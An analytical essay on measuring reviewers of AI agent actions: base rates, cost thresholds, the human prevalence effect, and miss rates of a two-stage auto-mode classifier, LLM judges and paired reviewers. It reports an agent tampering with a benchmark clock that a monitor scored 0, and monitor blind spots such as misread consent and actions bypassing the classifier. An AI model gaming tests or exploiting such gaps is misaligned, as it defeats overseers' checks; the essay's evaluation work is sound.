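Suppose an auditor with METR's 87% detection rate and 5% false alarm rate reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 664. The formula gives (6.64% − 5%) ÷ 82% = 2%, or 200 bad transcripts. The auditor missed 26 of them and wrongly flagged 490 others, but the estimate of the total number of bad transcripts is right.

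But that estimate depends on the 5% being right. If the auditor's actual false-alarm rate on these transcripts were 4%, the same 664 flags would imply a base rate of 3.2%, and if it were 6%, a base rate of 0.8%. METR's 5% comes from 1,014 harmless runs, which is consistent with a rate anywhere from about 4% to 6.5%. The raw count of flags is therefore a poor guide to how often bad behaviour occurs when it is rarer than false alarms.

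Having people read a modest number of the flagged transcripts fixes most of this. If they read 200 of the 664 and confirm 52 as bad, about 173 of the 664 are bad, and dividing by the 87% catch rate gives roughly 200 bad transcripts in total. The interval is then about 1.5% to 2.5%, and the false-alarm rate no longer affects the estimate. The catch rate still does, so the estimate would be too low if the reviewer had a blind spot that didn't show up in the test set.

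### When a flag is worth its cost

Whether 51 false alarms per catch is too many depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the case at hand is dangerous. Passing it costs p × C(miss) on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) × C(false alarm), if right decisions cost nothing. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

p > C(false alarm) ÷ (C(false alarm) + C(miss)).

Suppose that wrongly blocking the deletion of a code branch wastes one minute, while wrongly allowing it leads to two hours of repair. The reviewer should then block whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ 121, or 0.8%. For a scratch file that takes two minutes to recreate, the threshold is 1 ÷ 3, or 33%. A single threshold for both commands will be wrong for at least one of them. This rule is consistent with the earlier formula for the best slope on the ROC curve, but it applies to one case at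 a time.

The p in the rule has to be the probability that an action is dangerous in the field. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless actions, and 90% of the actions with a certain score are dangerous, which is odds of 9 to 1. At a field base rate of 1 dangerous action in 1,000, the odds for that score fall to 9 to 999, a probability of 0.9%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cutoff is 1%, so the reviewer should let these actions pass.

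Many monitors don't produce usable probabilities. METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10, and they rarely gave scores in between, although GPT-5 did better than the others. In one run, an agent that was supposed to make a program faster tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor gave this run a 0, so an engineer could have caught it only by setting the threshold low enough to flag every run.

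### Two settings compared

Auto mode's fast filter, used alone, misses 6.6% of dangerous actions but stops 8.5% of ordinary ones. Over 100,000 actions with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the choice looks like this:

| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| Filter alone | 6.6 | 8,492 | 1.1% |

The filter alone prevents 10.4 more misses but raises 8,092 more false alarms, or about 780 for each miss prevented. It is the better setting only if a miss does more harm than about 780 false alarms. If a false alarm wastes half a minute, a miss has to do more harm than six and a half hours of lost time. A wiped production database easily does that much harm, but many unauthorised actions do not.

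Adding the two extreme policies, passing everything and stopping everything, gives a complete list of which policy is cheapest at this base rate:

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Less than 5 | No reviewer |
| 5 to 780 | Both stages |
| 780 to about 13,900 | Filter alone |
| More than about 13,900 | Stop everything |

The break-even figure of 780 false alarms falls to about 77 if 1 action in 100 is dangerous and rises to about 7,800 if 1 in 10,000 is. It is also imprecise, because the difference in miss rates comes from five or six actions, out of the 52 dangerous ones in Anthropic's test set, that the filter flagged and the slower stage then released. The interval for that share is about 5% to 22%, so the break-even figure at 1 in 1,000 could be from about 370 to 1,800 false alarms.

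The choice depends on how much damage those five or six actions would do, and they may not be typical. If the slower stage mostly released actions that could do little damage, using the average damage across all dangerous actions would make the filter look better than it is.

### How rarity changes a human reviewer

These calculations hold the error rates fixed while the base rate changes. That is reasonable for a program with a fixed threshold, but people miss a larger share of dangerous cases when such cases are rare.

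People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists now call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner drew attention to it in 2005 in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that in an artificial baggage-screening task, the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Many real targets are even rarer. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the number of cancers at three or four per 1,000 women screened in North America.

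*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) is the best summary of the evidence and combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds for reporting one rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other images changed by 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

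For example, suppose a test set has equal numbers of dangerous and harmless cases, and a reviewer misses 10% of the dangerous ones and raises false alarms on 10% of the harmless ones. On the bell-curve model, the distance is 2.56. Suppose also that her miss rate rises to 35% when only 1 case in 100 is dangerous. If the distance stays the same, her false-alarm rate falls to about 1.5%. In 1,000 cases, she would then miss 3.5 dangerous ones and raise about 15 false alarms, compared with 1 miss and 99 false alarms at her test-set rates.

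If all mistakes are equally bad, this shift is an improvement, since the reviewer makes far fewer of them. Under the expected-cost rule, a reviewer should flag fewer cases as danger becomes rarer. The shift does harm only when a miss is more than about 34 times as bad as a false alarm, as it surely is with a bomb or a tumour. The reviewer is acting as though the two mistakes were closer to equally bad than her employer thinks they are.

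The rarity of targets also affects how people search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image when targets were rare and were quicker to answer that no target was present.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and American airport screeners, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But they also describe mixed results from earlier laboratory studies of radiologists. Some found a change in the radiologists' threshold, and others a change in their ability to detect targets.

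Feedback may explain part of the disagreement. The shift was larger in experiments where people were told after each image whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In one set of experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells, both experts and novices raised their thresholds when they got feedback, but not reliably without it. Reviewers at work seldom learn at once whether they were right, so laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem.

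In some tasks the effect reverses. When people sort items along a continuous scale without feedback, they start to include borderline items in a category when it becomes rare. Judging whether a command goes a little beyond what the user asked for is more like this kind of sorting than like looking for a knife in a bag. A human reviewer of ambiguous commands might therefore start raising more false alarms when real overreach is rare, but nobody seems to have tested this.

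The size of the effect is also uncertain. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean studies with weak results went unpublished, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include. In most of the experiments, 2% to 5% of items were targets, so estimating the effect at 1 in 1,000 requires extrapolation.

Employers have found the effect hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and it also increased false alarms, as one would expect from a remedy that lowers the threshold. Rewards may also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets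 were unequal, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward.

A test set in which dangerous cases are more common than at work favours a human reviewer over a program. The human's miss rate will probably be lower in the test than at work, while the program's will be about the same in both if its threshold is fixed and the cases are equally hard.

### When most alarms are false

People who investigate alarms also adapt to how often the alarms are real. After enough false alarms, they respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called alarm fatigue. The distracting collision warnings that led the Federal Aviation Administration to order a shutdown are one example of this danger.

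Computer security analysts face the same kind of queue. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) reports figures from Stellar Cyber, which sells software that sorts security alerts. In customer trials lasting 124 days, the software closed 8,047 alerts as false positives, 64% of all its verdicts. It classified another 1,875 as real threats and passed them on. These made up about 15% of its verdicts, close to the 17% in the worked example. The figures are the vendor's own, and they don't show how analysts react to the queue.

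Permission prompts are an extreme case, because the agent shows one for nearly every command that no rule covers. If a prompt counts as an alarm, almost every alarm is false. In Anthropic's August study, the testers' catch rate fell over a session, which fits alarm fatigue but may have other causes.

Limited time can reverse the ranking of two settings, even for an analyst who never loses interest. Suppose she can check 500 flagged actions a day, and an agent proposes 100,000 actions a day with a base rate of 1 in 1,000. With both stages on, auto mode would flag 483 actions, and she could check them all and find the 83 dangerous ones. The filter alone would flag 8,585, including 93 dangerous ones. If she checked 500 of those at random, she would find about 5 dangerous ones. She could start with the most suspicious actions instead, but that amounts to raising the threshold again.

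The mix of flagged cases may also affect her judgement. Dangerous actions make up 17% of the flags from both stages, but about 1% of the filter's flags. If the prevalence effect applies to this kind of work, she will miss a larger share of the dangerous actions in the filter's flags, even among those she reads.

The harm from a false alarm therefore depends on who receives it and how many came before it, so the rule can't use a fixed value for it. When auto mode blocks an action, the alarm usually goes back to the agent, which tries something else and doesn't get fatigued. The filter's 8,492 false alarms would do much more harm if each interrupted a person.

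### An AI reviewer that knew the error rate

An AI reviewer can also change how carefully it checks when it learns how common errors are. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a study of 540 sessions with Claude models, tested this in 120 reviews by telling the reviewer the true error rate of the drafts it checked.

Each draft was a short brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and contained either no error or one planted wrong figure. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one figure at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore counts as 27 minutes and an uncaught error as 600 minutes, so a full check is better than no check when more than 27 ÷ 600, or 4.5%, of drafts contain an error.

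The reviewer followed this arithmetic fairly closely. When the known share of drafts with an error was 2%, it checked nothing in about three reviews out of four. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it always did. In 96% of the reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine.

Partial checks would sometimes have been better. In a separate part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and measured how many planted errors the reviewer caught. Those catch rates give the expected cost per draft, in minutes of checking plus minutes lost to uncaught errors:

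| Lines checked | Errors caught | Cost at 2% errors | Cost at 5% errors | Cost at 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 12.0 | 30.0 | 60.0 |
| 1 | 32% | 11.2 | 23.4 | 43.8 |
| 3 | 48% | 15.2 | 24.6 | 40.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 27.0 | 27.0 | 27.0 |

At error rates of 2% and 5%, a single lookup loses the least time, because the reviewer's choice of line found the error about twice as often as a random choice would have. The reviewer instead checked everything or nothing, which lost less than a minute more per draft at 2% and about four minutes more at 5%. This difference is uncertain because the reviewer's 32% success rate with one lookup comes from 25 drafts. If the true rate were 17%, the low end of its interval, a single lookup would be slightly worse than the best all-or-nothing choice at both error rates.

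Lijo had expected the amount of checking to rise gradually. In his model, the chance of finding an existing error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/k), where k is the average time it takes to find one. If an uncaught error costs c minutes and a repair costs R, the best checking time for drafts with error rate q is

V = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = k ÷ (c − R).

When the share of drafts with an error is below q₀, checking isn't worth the reviewer's time. With k = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, q₀ is 0.85%. The best checking time is then about 4 minutes when 2% of drafts have an error and about 12 minutes when 10% do. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts reach the client with an error. On this model, a better drafter saves the reviewer time but doesn't make the final product safer until the drafter's error rate falls below q₀. The experiment couldn't test that prediction properly because nine lookups caught every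 error.

The reviewer did much worse when it was told the wrong error rate. Lijo gave it 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told it the rate was 3%. It checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs. When it was told the true rate, it checked far more, and no wrong figure got through. Per draft, the false rate saved about 21 minutes of checking but lost 135 minutes to uncaught errors.

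A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% claim unverified and then checked nothing. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the wrong figure, so all of the harm came from not looking. This resembles a person stopping a search early because she expects to find nothing, except that her expectation comes from experience and the model's came from a sentence in its instructions.

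The experiment covers one model and one kind of document, with the costs written into the prompt, and leaves out false alarms. Lijo, an independent researcher, ran it on his own subscription. It does show that an operator can change an AI reviewer's miss rate a great deal by telling it how reliable the work is, so an evaluator has to record any such information in the reviewer's instructions.

An operator who wants to stop checking altogether needs evidence that errors are rare enough. If k cases in a row contain no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ k with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 4.5% therefore takes about 67 error-free drafts in a row. For agents' commands, the rate usually has to be much lower. If reading a permission prompt takes 10 seconds and a miss wastes two hours, reading saves time as long as more than about 1 command in 720 is dangerous, generously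 assuming that the reader catches every dangerous command. To show that the rate is lower than that, an operator would have to check about 2,160 commands and find none dangerous.

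## Which kinds of mistake each reviewer makes

Two reviewers can each miss 10 of 100 dangerous commands but allow very different amounts of harm. If one lets through ten deletions of temporary files and the other ten deletions of customer records, the second reviewer's misses do far more damage. Misses can also be random or systematic. An engineer who skips one prompt in ten at random misses about a tenth of every kind of dangerous command, but if a program always misses one particular kind, an attacker who discovers the gap can use it every time. An evaluator should therefore record how each miss came about and how much harm it could do.

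### Four ways to let a dangerous case through

A reviewer has to look at the case, notice the detail that matters, judge what it means and carry out the decision. A miss can arise at any of these steps, and the remedies differ:

| Kind of mistake | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | A user approves a prompt without reading it | Fewer prompts |
| Looking without seeing | A programmer runs a test that exposes a defect but overlooks the wrong number in the output | A clearer display |
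| Seeing but misjudging | A classifier recognises a deletion but wrongly concludes that the user asked for it | Better rules or more context |
| Judging rightly but acting wrongly | An engineer decides to refuse a command and presses the approve key out of habit | A confirmation step |

Reviewers can overlook the part that matters even when they review the rest. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files, the text files that tell coding agents how to behave in a project. In 949 of them, reviewers commented on other parts of the change but not on the instruction file. Some may have read the file and found nothing to criticise, but most changes to instruction files come with other files, usually code, which also take up reviewers' attention.

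Programs can also fail to act on a correct judgment. For example, one AI peer reviewer noted errors in its working log but left them out of its final review.

The final verdict alone rarely shows which kind of mistake occurred. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans, some of them with help from an AI model. The doctors often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them. A doctor might have skipped the text, overlooked one item, disagreed with it or forgotten to write it down, and the plan would look the same. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator needs a record of the process, such as which files the reviewer opened, where she looked and what reasons she gave. A program's written reasoning can serve the same purpose, although it may not accurately describe how the program reached its verdict.

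### Recognising the danger but misreading consent

Auto mode's typical miss is of the third kind. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a force-push (which overwrites a code project's shared history), but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier took this as permission to force-push. In other cases it treated the user's approval of one earlier action as covering a similar new one.

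The miss rates given earlier fit this description, because the fast filter flagged most of the missed actions and the slower stage then released them. Anthropic also tried a version of the classifier that saw the agent's actions but none of the user's messages. It missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The classifier therefore needs the user's messages to judge an action, even though they also lead it to miss some dangerous ones.

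A longer list of dangerous commands would do little about such misses, because the classifier already detects the danger. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions and has found no fix that does more good than harm. A user who reads the prompt is well placed to catch this kind of mistake because they know what they meant, even if the classifier is better at detecting dangerous commands in general.

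### Wrong content and missing content

When a reviewer checks a document or plan, it also matters whether an error is one of commission (wrong content, such as an invented citation) or omission (missing content that was needed, such as the precedent left out of the legal brief in Williams's example).

A reviewer who reads only the output may be unable to detect an omission, however skilled or attentive she is. A clinical note that leaves out a patient's penicillin allergy can be word for word the same as a correct note about a patient who has no allergies. Unless the text contains a clue, such as a diagnosis based on a finding that appears nowhere else in the note, the reviewer needs an outside source, such as a recording of the consultation. The same is true of commands, since an instruction to delete a database looks the same whether or not a backup exists.

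Having the source is not enough, however. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that compare a clinical note with the transcript of the consultation. They used 495 pairs of notes, each made up of a correct note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 293 copies and added or altered content in 202. The eight versions of the judge differed in whether they had to check for completeness, whether they gave a yes-or-no answer or a score, and whether they ran once or eight times.

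The judges scored the faulty copy below the correct note in 79% to 94% of pairs when content had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. In practice, a judge has no correct copy to compare a note with. Under that condition, the best of the scoring judges flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, so its flags barely distinguished between the two.

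These judges all used one OpenAI model with step-by-step reasoning switched off to limit the cost. Fox and colleagues reran two of the designs with a Google model, and one of them flagged about 20% of the notes with a missing fact and at most 3.6% of the complete ones. The detection rate therefore depends on the model, but missing content remained much harder to detect than wrong content. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that language models struggle to identify deleted passages even when given both the original and the shortened document, although simple rules can solve this task.

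The most effective remedy was to ask about specific facts instead of asking whether anything was missing. A program that listed the facts established in the transcript and then checked the note for each one flagged 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of the complete notes. A single prompt telling a model to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both methods miss most omissions, and Fox and colleagues settled on the rules for flagging a note only after the tests. They also have a commercial interest, though the judge they use in their own product did hardly better than chance on omissions.

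People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, both when content was wrong and when it was missing. Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as only indicative because that study used a different task and different documents.

If the difference is real, the mix of errors in a test can determine which reviewer catches more. Suppose an AI catches 90% of wrong statements and 10% of omissions, while a doctor catches 30% of each. On a test with equal numbers of both, the AI catches 50% of the errors and the doctor 30%. If 80% of the errors are omissions, the AI catches 26% and the doctor still catches 30%. Such a mix is realistic, since omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors in three audits of AI-written clinical notes that Fox and colleagues cite.

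### Human and AI comments on instruction files

Yang and colleagues found a similar division of attention in the reviews of instruction files. Their coders sorted the comments into 16 categories without knowing who had written them. These six show the largest contrasts:

| Subject of the comment | Share of human comments | Share of AI comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
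| A stated fact is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content is too trivial to include | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule should not exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The content conflicts with another rule or source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

For every 100 changes they reviewed, people raised about 47 points about missing content and AI reviewers raised about 11. These counts agree with the shares, which can mislead on their own because a reviewer who adds a hundred comments on spelling lowers the share of every other kind of comment.

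People and AI both reviewed 139 changes that included an AI-written instruction file. In 109 of them (78%), a person raised a valid concern that the AI missed. Yang and colleagues don't report how often the AI raised a valid concern that people missed, so we can't tell from the 78% which reviewer was better. People who could see the AI's comments may also have left out points it had already made.

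An AI reviewer may be able to find mistakes that it doesn't comment on, since a project's developers may have set it up to check only formatting. Yang and colleagues therefore ran three AI products on 446 of the changes, each with access to the full project, and compared the results with 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised and the researchers had validated. OpenCode found 3.9% of these concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. Together they found 6.9%.

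Two human judges counted a match only if they could quote a continuous passage of the AI's review that raised the same concern in the same direction. The AI could word the concern differently or propose another solution, but praise or a neutral description did not count.

More importantly, the human concerns were the standard, so an AI reviewer got no credit for finding a real problem that people had overlooked. People's own misses weren't counted, which made the human miss rate zero by construction, whereas in the Linux test it was 100% by construction.

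Yang and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers are "structurally blind" to concerns that need human judgement, but their results only partly support this. The AI reviewers commented on formatting more than any other subject, yet OpenCode recovered only two of the 76 human concerns about it, and the others recovered none. The products did not do especially badly on missing content, where OpenCode recovered 4.2% of the concerns, slightly more than its overall rate. Recovery may be low partly because two reviewers pick different points from the many they could make about a page of prose. Scoring a second human reviewer by the same rule would show how much this contributes, but the study did not include one.

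Some of the misses mattered. Where the outcome was on record, the people who made the changes acted on 71% of the concerns that all three products had missed, compared with 55% of those that at least one had raised. Some misses were also worse than saying nothing. One instruction file referred to an old folder that did not exist, and OpenCode listed the passage among the file's good points.

### Who caught whose mistakes in X-ray experiments

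*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) compares people and AI agents in the same work, using three sessions at a large X-ray facility at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States. One scientist directed a team of Claude agents. A lead agent passed on the instructions, and four specialist agents ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

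An AI model went through the complete message logs and found 392 corrections of an earlier claim or action. It identified who had introduced the error in 356 of them. These are the totals for the three sessions:

| Error introduced by | Errors | Caught by whoever made it | Caught by the scientist | Caught by another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 2 | – | 19 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 88 | 27 | 75 |
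| Specialist agents | 145 | 39 | 26 | 80 |

The logs can't be used to calculate miss rates, because they record only the errors that somebody noticed. The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text, so the small number of human errors isn't evidence that the scientist was more reliable.

The table shows that the agents caught many of their own mistakes and most of the scientist's. The scientist's errors were mainly slips, such as naming the wrong data folder or giving a value off by a factor of ten. The agents could catch these by checking files and calibration data.

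The scientist often found errors by looking at plots and asking whether the results made physical sense. In one case, the lead agent had checked the setting for the smallest allowed step between measurements and confirmed that it was 0.01 mm. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the points lay on a 0.05 mm grid, and a specialist agent then corrected the program.

The evidence for this division of labour comes from one scientist at one instrument. A Claude model assigned the labels, judging the work of other Claude models. Two OpenAI models confirmed 84% and 79% of the reconstructed corrections, and a human annotator confirmed 18 in a sample of 21.

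### Recording severity beside kind

Risk analysts, as Williams explains, ask how often a failure happens, how severe it is and how likely someone is to catch it before it does harm. A miss rate ignores severity. Suppose that 100 dangerous commands consist of 80 minor ones that each take half an hour to undo, 15 moderate ones that take 8 hours and 5 severe ones that take 200 hours. Two reviewers produce these invented results:

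| | Minor missed | Moderate missed | Severe missed | Total missed | Harm left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 626 hours |
| Reviewer B | 16 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 232 hours |

Reviewer A misses half as many commands as Reviewer B, but the commands A misses would do 2.7 times as much harm. All 100 commands together would do 1,160 hours of harm. Dividing the harm from each reviewer's missed commands by this total gives a severity-weighted miss rate of 54% for A and 20% for B. Their ordinary miss rates are 10% and 20%.

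The ranking holds whenever a missed severe command loses more than 3 hours, because B's 12 extra minor misses lose 6 hours in total and A misses two more severe commands. But there were only five severe commands, so the difference between catching two and catching four could easily be luck. An evaluator can plant more severe cases, measure the miss rate separately for each grade of severity, and then weight the grades by how often they occur in real work.

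To grade mistakes in medical advice, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions using the World Health Organization's definitions of harm. Each action received three ratings, which covered both the harm of taking a wrong action and the harm of omitting a right one. Because the ratings depend only on the action, the same mistake counts equally whether a human or an automated system makes it.

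The AI systems that Wu and colleagues tested made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of those errors were omissions. A reviewer who checks only what the advice contains would therefore miss most of them. Wu and colleagues also scored a policy of doing nothing, which involves no wrong treatment but could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases.

*IatroBench* (2026) shows how much counting omissions can change a model's ranking. It scores medical answers from six AI models separately for harmful content and harmful omissions, and all six scored worse on omissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the lowest score for harmful content, 0.09, but 18 of its 125 answers were empty. An empty answer contains no harmful content, so it can only be counted as an omission. With the empty answers included, GPT-5.2 had the second-worst omission score, 1.13. Without them, its score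 would be about 0.65, the best of the six.

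## Calculating what still gets through after a second review

In many organisations, a second reviewer checks cases after the first. The number of dangerous cases that get past both depends on who can overrule whom and how often the second reviewer catches what the first missed.

### Three ways to combine two reviewers

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of dangerous cases and raise false alarms on 10% of harmless ones. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so the second reviewer does no worse than usual on cases the first got wrong.

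If either reviewer can stop a case, a dangerous one gets through only when both miss it, which happens in 20% × 20%, or 4%, of dangerous cases. Harmless cases also have to get past both reviewers, and 90% × 90%, or 81%, do. The false-alarm rate is therefore 19%.

If both reviewers must flag a case to stop it, they stop only the 64% of dangerous cases that both catch (80% × 80%), and the other 36% get through. In return, only 1% of harmless cases (10% × 10%) cause a false alarm.

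An organisation can also have the second reviewer look only at what the first flagged, and release whatever seems harmless. The rates are then

miss rate = first reviewer's miss rate + (first reviewer's catch rate × share of those catches that the second releases),

false-alarm rate = first reviewer's false-alarm rate × share of those false alarms that the second upholds.

For the same two reviewers, this gives 20% + 80% × 20%, or 36%, and 10% × 10%, or 1%. The results match those for requiring agreement, because in both arrangements a pass from either reviewer lets the case through. Checking only the flags just takes less work. With 10 dangerous commands in 1,000, the workloads are as follows:

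| Arrangement | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cases the second reviewer has to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% | – |
| Either can stop a case | 4% | 19% | 893 (those the first passed) |
| Both must agree to stop it | 36% | 1% | 1,000, if both read everything |
| Second reads only the flags | 36% | 1% | 107 |

A second reviewer who sees only the cases the first reviewer flagged can remove false alarms but can't catch the problems the first one missed. Even a perfect second reviewer would leave the miss rate at the first reviewer's 20%.

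Adding an independent reviewer works better than moving one reviewer's threshold. Under the bell-curve model, a single reviewer who lowered her threshold until she missed only 4% of dangerous cases would wrongly stop 35% of harmless ones, while the pair would wrongly stop 19%. Much of that advantage disappears if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes.

### The two-stage classifier

In auto mode's classifier, a slower second stage reviews only the actions that a fast filter flags. In Anthropic's March evaluation, adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it cleared about 95% of the filter's false alarms (8.1 ÷ 8.5). Misses rose from 6.6% to 17% of overreaching actions, so the second stage wrongly cleared about 11% of the 93.4% that the filter had caught (10.4 ÷ 93.4). Among the synthetic attempts to send data outside, it wrongly cleared about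 4% of those the filter had caught.

The slower stage is useful despite the added misses because it upholds 89% of the correct flags but only about 5% of the false ones. An upheld flag therefore multiplies the odds of danger by about 19. The filter's flag had already multiplied them by 11, so the two stages together give the factor of about 208 used earlier to calculate precision.

The slower stage reads the same messages and commands as the filter, with only a different closing instruction. Because it reasons step by step, it might have caught some of the 6.6% of dangerous actions that the filter passed, but those actions never reached it. If the slower stage stopped approving dangerous actions that the filter had flagged, the pipeline's miss rate would fall to 6.6%. Getting below that would require the filter to flag more actions.

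The user can also let through commands that the classifier has blocked. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer route, but sometimes it asks the user for permission to go ahead. Suppose it asked about one in ten of the dangerous commands the classifier blocked, and the user approved 86% of them, the same share that testers let through in the August study. The share of dangerous commands that get through would rise from the classifier's 11% miss rate to 11% + 89% × 10% × 86%, or about 19%. The one in ten is invented, and a user who knows about the block may read more carefully. Anthropic doesn't allow this kind of approval for some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside service. To run one of those, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command personally.

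### A second reviewer who reads only some of the cases

Few organisations can afford to have a person read everything a program passes. If either reviewer can stop a case but the second reads only part of what the first passed, then

residual miss rate = first miss rate × (1 − share of those misses that the second reads × the second's catch rate on them).

If the same second reviewer reads only a random 10% of the cases the first reviewer passed, the combined miss rate is 20% × (1 − 0.1 × 0.8), or 18.4%. A random sample like this is useful for measuring the first reviewer's miss rate, but it prevents little harm. To halve that miss rate, the second reviewer would have to read 62.5% of the passed cases.

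Choosing cases by suspicion is more effective. If the most suspicious 10% of the passed cases contain 60% of the misses, reading them lowers the miss rate from 20% to 20% × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8), or 10.4%. This works only if the first reviewer had some doubt about the cases it missed. The monitor that gave a score of 0 to an agent tampering with a clock would have ranked that run last for a second review.

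When the second reviewer reads only flagged cases and can't get through all of them, the organisation has to decide whether to block or release the rest. Suppose the first reviewer catches 80% of dangerous cases, and the second has time to read half of the flagged ones. If unread cases stay blocked, 28% of dangerous cases get through and 5.5% of harmless ones remain stopped. If the organisation releases them, 68% of dangerous cases get through and 0.5% of harmless ones remain stopped. Releasing unread cases more than doubles the number of misses, with no change in either reviewer's accuracy.

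The first reviewer may not see every case. In the test of auto mode on ambiguous requests, 36% of the unauthorised actions never reached the classifier, so even a flawless classifier could not have stopped them. Users' settings can also let actions bypass the classifier, because in auto mode the agent applies a user's narrow permission rules before the classifier runs. It sets aside only rules broad enough to let it run arbitrary code.

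### Missing the same cases

Real reviewers' mistakes are seldom independent. The correct formula for two reviewers who can each stop a case is

residual miss rate = first miss rate × second reviewer's miss rate on the cases that the first missed.

The second reviewer's overall miss rate is the wrong number to use here, though it is often the only one available.

In the August study, the testers and the classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands, so we can calculate how many would have got past both. The classifier missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands. If they had caught the same share of those 116, they would have stopped about 16 and left 100, or 9.5% of the total. They actually stopped 6 of the 116, or 5.2%, which leaves 110 commands, or 10.4% of the total. Adding an average tester to the classifier would have lowered the miss rate by only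 about half a percentage point.

The order of the two reviews doesn't change how many commands get through. If the testers go first, they miss 910 commands, and the classifier catches 800 of those, which again leaves 110. But adding the classifier to the testers catches 800 more commands, while adding the testers to the classifier catches 6 more and requires people to read 1,053 prompts.

The 5.2% is based on only six cases, so its interval is about 2% to 11%. Testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, which is above that whole range. A standard test of independence gives a value of 7.9. If the two reviews were independent, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time. This evidence for dependence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands.

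The overlap is a little surprising, because the testers probably missed most commands by not reading them. If one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, the testers would have caught about the same share of the commands the classifier missed as of those it caught. Fatigue can't easily explain the overlap either, because the classifier's catch rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. The most likely explanation is that some commands looked less alarming than others, so both the classifier and the testers who did read were more likely to miss them.

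Even when nobody has counted the misses two reviewers share, their separate miss rates set limits on the residual miss rate. It can't be higher than the better reviewer's miss rate, because everything that gets past both has to get past the better one. For two reviewers who each miss 20%, it could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. An engineer who really did stop 98% of the dangerous commands would keep the residual miss rate at or below 2%, however closely her mistakes matched the classifier's. Improving the human reviewer would therefore stop far more dangerous commands here than making the two reviewers' mistakes independent, which would stop only about 10 more of the 1,053.

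Researchers often report dependence as a correlation r between two reviewers' errors. If their miss rates are m₁ and m₂, then

residual miss rate = m₁ × m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

The average correlation among AI judges from different companies was 0.42. Two reviewers with that correlation who each miss 10% of dangerous cases would both miss 4.8% of them, almost five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. But a low correlation isn't always reassuring. The correlation between the testers and the classifier was only 0.09 because the testers missed nearly everything, yet their catch rate still fell by more than half on the commands where they were needed.

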